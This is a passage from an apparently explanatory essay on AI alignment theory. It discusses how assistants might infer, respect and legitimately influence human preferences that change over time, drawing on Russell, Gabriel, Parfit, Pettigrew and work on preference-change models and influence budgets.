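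Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align an AI system with norms that suit its social role. An assistant, for example, should meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. It would be open about not knowing what its user wants, help her think through a hard choice without claiming to know the answer, and let her values develop without manipulating them. Developers already do something like this when they ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful. The raters judge how well an answer meets a standard, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

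The usual descriptions of such training still rely on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Its sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback, so the finding probably overstates how common this is in the field.

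*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and how her values support one another. Such a model should show whether someone puts her career before her relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others, which a ranking of her preferences cannot show. It should also help to distinguish a change of values that she would endorse on reflection from drift or manipulation.

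In one existing method, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who would otherwise repeat a political slogan may say they would look at whether the girl feels supported. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

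### Reasons also have to be inferred

An observer who studies a person's reasons instead of their preferences still has to find out what those reasons are. If the woman gave friendship twice the weight and scored each restaurant half as high on it, she would make the same bookings. Adding stages to the model of a decision gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal a person's values, and suggest combining them with what language models have learnt about evaluative words.

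They also suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. The observer would then treat many mistakes as reasonable shortcuts, and trust decisions more when people have thought about them for longer. This could rule out some of the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it is still an assumption. It wouldn't have settled the gambling case, since the student kept both answers after half an hour of discussion.

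Interviews have the same weakness as the bets, because a person may work out her reasons in response to the questions. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that, after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. If the woman tells a chatbot that she values loyalty, she may be reporting a reason that guided her bookings or one she acquired during the conversation.

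Norms can change too. People's idea of a helpful assistant may shift as they get used to having one, partly because of how present assistants behave. But people can settle norms openly, which is an advantage over private preferences. A company can publish a rule that its assistant must not flatter users, and critics can argue with it, without anyone having to discover what the rule was before they discussed it. Part of the problem then becomes one of decision rather than inference. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, an assistant that follows agreed norms still has to learn what each user wants, and no norm for good assistants determines where the woman should eat on Friday.

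### A law of change

Even if a person constructs her preferences, she may do so in a regular way. An observer could then learn the rule by which her answers form and change instead of looking for a fixed ranking.

Under such a rule, the student might start from a bet's average value and move 13.6% of the way towards the prize. This gives 550 points for the long shot and 388 for the safe bet, which he priced at 400. Fitting one number to two prices proves little, but with a rule like this and another for choices, we could predict both of his answers without knowing which bet he really prefers.

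Kanwal and Tran propose a general version. They represent a person's preferences as a hidden state θ, which changes along with her beliefs b and the state of the world x:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

The symbols with a dash are the values at the next step, and the formula gives their probability distribution P, which depends on everything to the right of the bar. The system's action is a, such as suggesting a restaurant, and m is the way it presents information or asks questions, such as showing the woman one restaurant or ten. Carroll and colleagues' DR-MDP puts beliefs and preferences into a single state, while Kanwal and Tran separate them and also separate what an algorithm does from how its designers built the interface.

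The formula allows preferences to form during an interaction, since θ′ can depend on the question. The observer doesn't need a ranking that existed beforehand, but must assume that P, the law that governs the preference, stays the same.

### When the law changes too

Contact with other people can also change how easily a person is influenced. Suppose the woman's preference for Thai over Italian food starts at +1, and each dinner with the friend moves it a tenth of the way towards −1. After ten dinners it is

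−1 + 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ −0.30

Now suppose that each dinner also makes her trust the friend more, so that the fraction rises by 0.02 each time, from 0.10 at the first dinner to 0.28 at the tenth. Her preference ends up at about −0.76. An observer who measured the fraction at the first dinner and assumed it was fixed would predict a much weaker preference for Italian food.

The observer can repair the model by adding trust to the state, along with a rule for how trust grows. If that rule also changes, he can add something else. He can rewrite any changing law as a fixed law with a larger state, just as a defender of fixed tastes can always add a person's past experience to her utility function. No observation can therefore refute the idea of a law of change, but the idea predicts nothing until somebody specifies what is in the state and how each part changes.

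The observer can test more specific laws if the same kind of change happens repeatedly. If the woman makes several friends, he can check whether her trust grew in the same way each time. But some experiences, such as having a first child or losing a religious faith, happen only once, so her record contains no earlier case to learn from. Records of other people help only if she responds as they did. The observer may therefore have no way of knowing beforehand how such an experience will change her, however long he has watched.

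An assistant that knows how the woman's friends change her preferences may also alter that influence. If it tells her that she always ends up liking what her friends like, she may start to resist them. The observer can count such remarks among the assistant's actions, but he then needs data on how people react to predictions about themselves.

A law of change is therefore most useful for repeated contact over fairly short periods. Even then, it describes how the woman's preferences will change under each policy, but not how they should change. Kanwal and Tran accept that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

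### Uncertainty about preferences

Stuart Russell responds to several of these difficulties in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. An uncertain machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people correct it. Russell also allows for people who do not know their own preferences. He says, for example, that he does not know whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting.

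This works well for durian, because one bite will probably settle the question, but less well if there is no preference to discover yet. Suppose a machine considers only two possibilities for the student, that he prefers the safe bet or that he prefers the long shot. However uncertain it is at first, the two probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves none for the possibility that he has no ranking of the two. Watching his choices would make the machine confident that he prefers the safe bet, and watching his prices would make it confident that he prefers the long shot. Uncertainty protects the student only if the machine's possibilities include incomplete rankings and answers that depend on the question.

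### Why a known preference may lack authority

Suppose an observer overcame these problems and knew exactly what someone preferred. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that it would still be unclear why an AI system should act on the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, because of addiction or because they don't know the consequences. They also have preferences about how others should live, and satisfying those could restrict other people's freedom.

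Gabriel's third point, which he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Someone who has always been poor may stop hoping for more than she has. Her modest preferences could be sincere, stable and easy to infer, but a system that served them faithfully would help to keep her poor. More data about her choices would not solve this problem, because the data are already accurate. Gabriel concludes more generally that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself show what anyone ought to do.

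One reply is that a system which sets aside a person's preferences must replace them with something else. It could serve the preferences she would have if she were rational and well informed. But someone would have to decide what counts as well informed, and Gabriel points out that a fully informed person can still want to harm herself or others. The system could instead promote her well-being, but it might then overrule her whenever its assessment of what is good for her differs from her own. For example, a woman who books a restaurant with greasy food may know about the grease and want it anyway.

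Gabriel therefore recommends combining several considerations under moral principles, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles. On this view, a system should take revealed preferences into account as evidence, but they don't automatically determine what it should do.

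### Earlier and later selves

When a person's preferences change, their earlier and later selves can disagree, which raises the further question of which self has authority. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks, but in middle age he asks her to revoke it.

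His wife already knows what he wanted as a young man, what he wants now and how he changed, so watching him for longer wouldn't tell her whether to keep her promise. She has to decide that herself, and an AI system in her position, or the people who designed it, would have to decide too.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a way of making such decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and averages their utilities:

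U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + …

Here Uᵢ(x) is the value that self i gives to option x, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the woman's old self values a Thai dinner at 2 and an Italian one at 1, and her new self does the reverse. If the old self has weight w, the Thai dinner is worth 1 + w overall and the Italian one 2 − w. The Thai dinner is better whenever w is above one half, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

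Which dinner is better also depends on whether both selves use the same scale. If the new self's values were three times as large, the Thai dinner would be better only when w was above three quarters. Her choices can't show whether the scales match, because a person's choices don't determine the scale of her rewards. Better evidence about how strongly she feels might narrow the range of possible scales, but it wouldn't determine how much her old self should count. Pettigrew does not claim that one set of weights is right for everyone.

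Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people should be divided this way. They cite philosophers who argue that practical unity makes someone a single person. Unlike the members of a group, the woman has to make plans, keep promises and live with the results as one person. This is a good reason for an assistant to respect commitments that she still regards as her own. It helps less in the nobleman's case, because he no longer regards the document as his.

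### Judging how the change came about

We could ask whether the process that led from the earlier self to the later one was legitimate, instead of choosing between them. Nora Ammann's work on value change, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on, takes this approach. The woman's new taste may deserve full weight if the friend patiently taught her about Italian food, but it may not if the friend lied to her or mocked her until she gave in.

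Russell suggests using people's own preferences about how their preferences change. Many people think that travelling widely or taking time to reflect would improve their preferences, even though they don't know what their new preferences would be. He calls a process neutral if the person doesn't expect it to push her preferences in any particular direction. But an AI system may be able to predict a change that she can't. If a film service knows that 90% of people who follow its exploration programme come to love documentaries, the programme is neutral from the point of view of a user who doesn't expect this, but not from the service's.

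Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change a person's preferences. It should avoid creating conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when its estimate of what she wants is uncertain. They also want her to endorse the result on reflection, but they judge this by the preferences she ends up with. A system that turned her into a conspiracy theorist would pass the endorsement test if she was now glad of the change, although it should fail the test about factual beliefs.

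Another of their limits applies to the total amount of influence. At each step, it measures the distance d between the preferences expected under the system's policy π and those expected under a baseline policy π₀, and adds the distances up:

Σ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B

The budget B is the most influence the designers will allow. Suppose the assistant shifts the woman's preference by 0.1 in its first week and then leaves it there. The shift counts again every week, so a budget of 5 runs out after 50 weeks. Any lasting change, however small or welcome, eventually exceeds the budget if the system runs for long enough. Yet a system that was equally likely to push her strongly towards Thai food or strongly towards Italian would use none of the budget, because the two possibilities cancel out in the average. Better formulas could fix these flaws, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and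 Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

Edelman and colleagues look instead at whether a new value improves on the old one from the person's own point of view. It might correct an error or include something she had overlooked. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each matters. The woman might similarly say that she used to judge restaurants only by how spicy the food was, and now notices how well they cook it.

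People can give such explanations sincerely after almost any change. The conspiracy theorist would also say that he had corrected an error. An observer can check some of these claims by finding out whether the theory is true or whether the friend lied about a chef. A stricter test would be whether the person would have accepted the reason before the change. That would protect the woman from some manipulation, but it would also count against changes that a person can appreciate only afterwards, such as learning to love difficult music. Designers cannot learn how to balance these two risks from any record of her behaviour.

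The woman could have decided some of this before she met the friend, by telling her assistant to follow any new tastes in food but hold her to her old budget. Those instructions would have guided the assistant better than her bookings could. But she would also have been letting her earlier self decide how much her later self counts, as the nobleman did, and her instructions might have depended on how the assistant worded the question.
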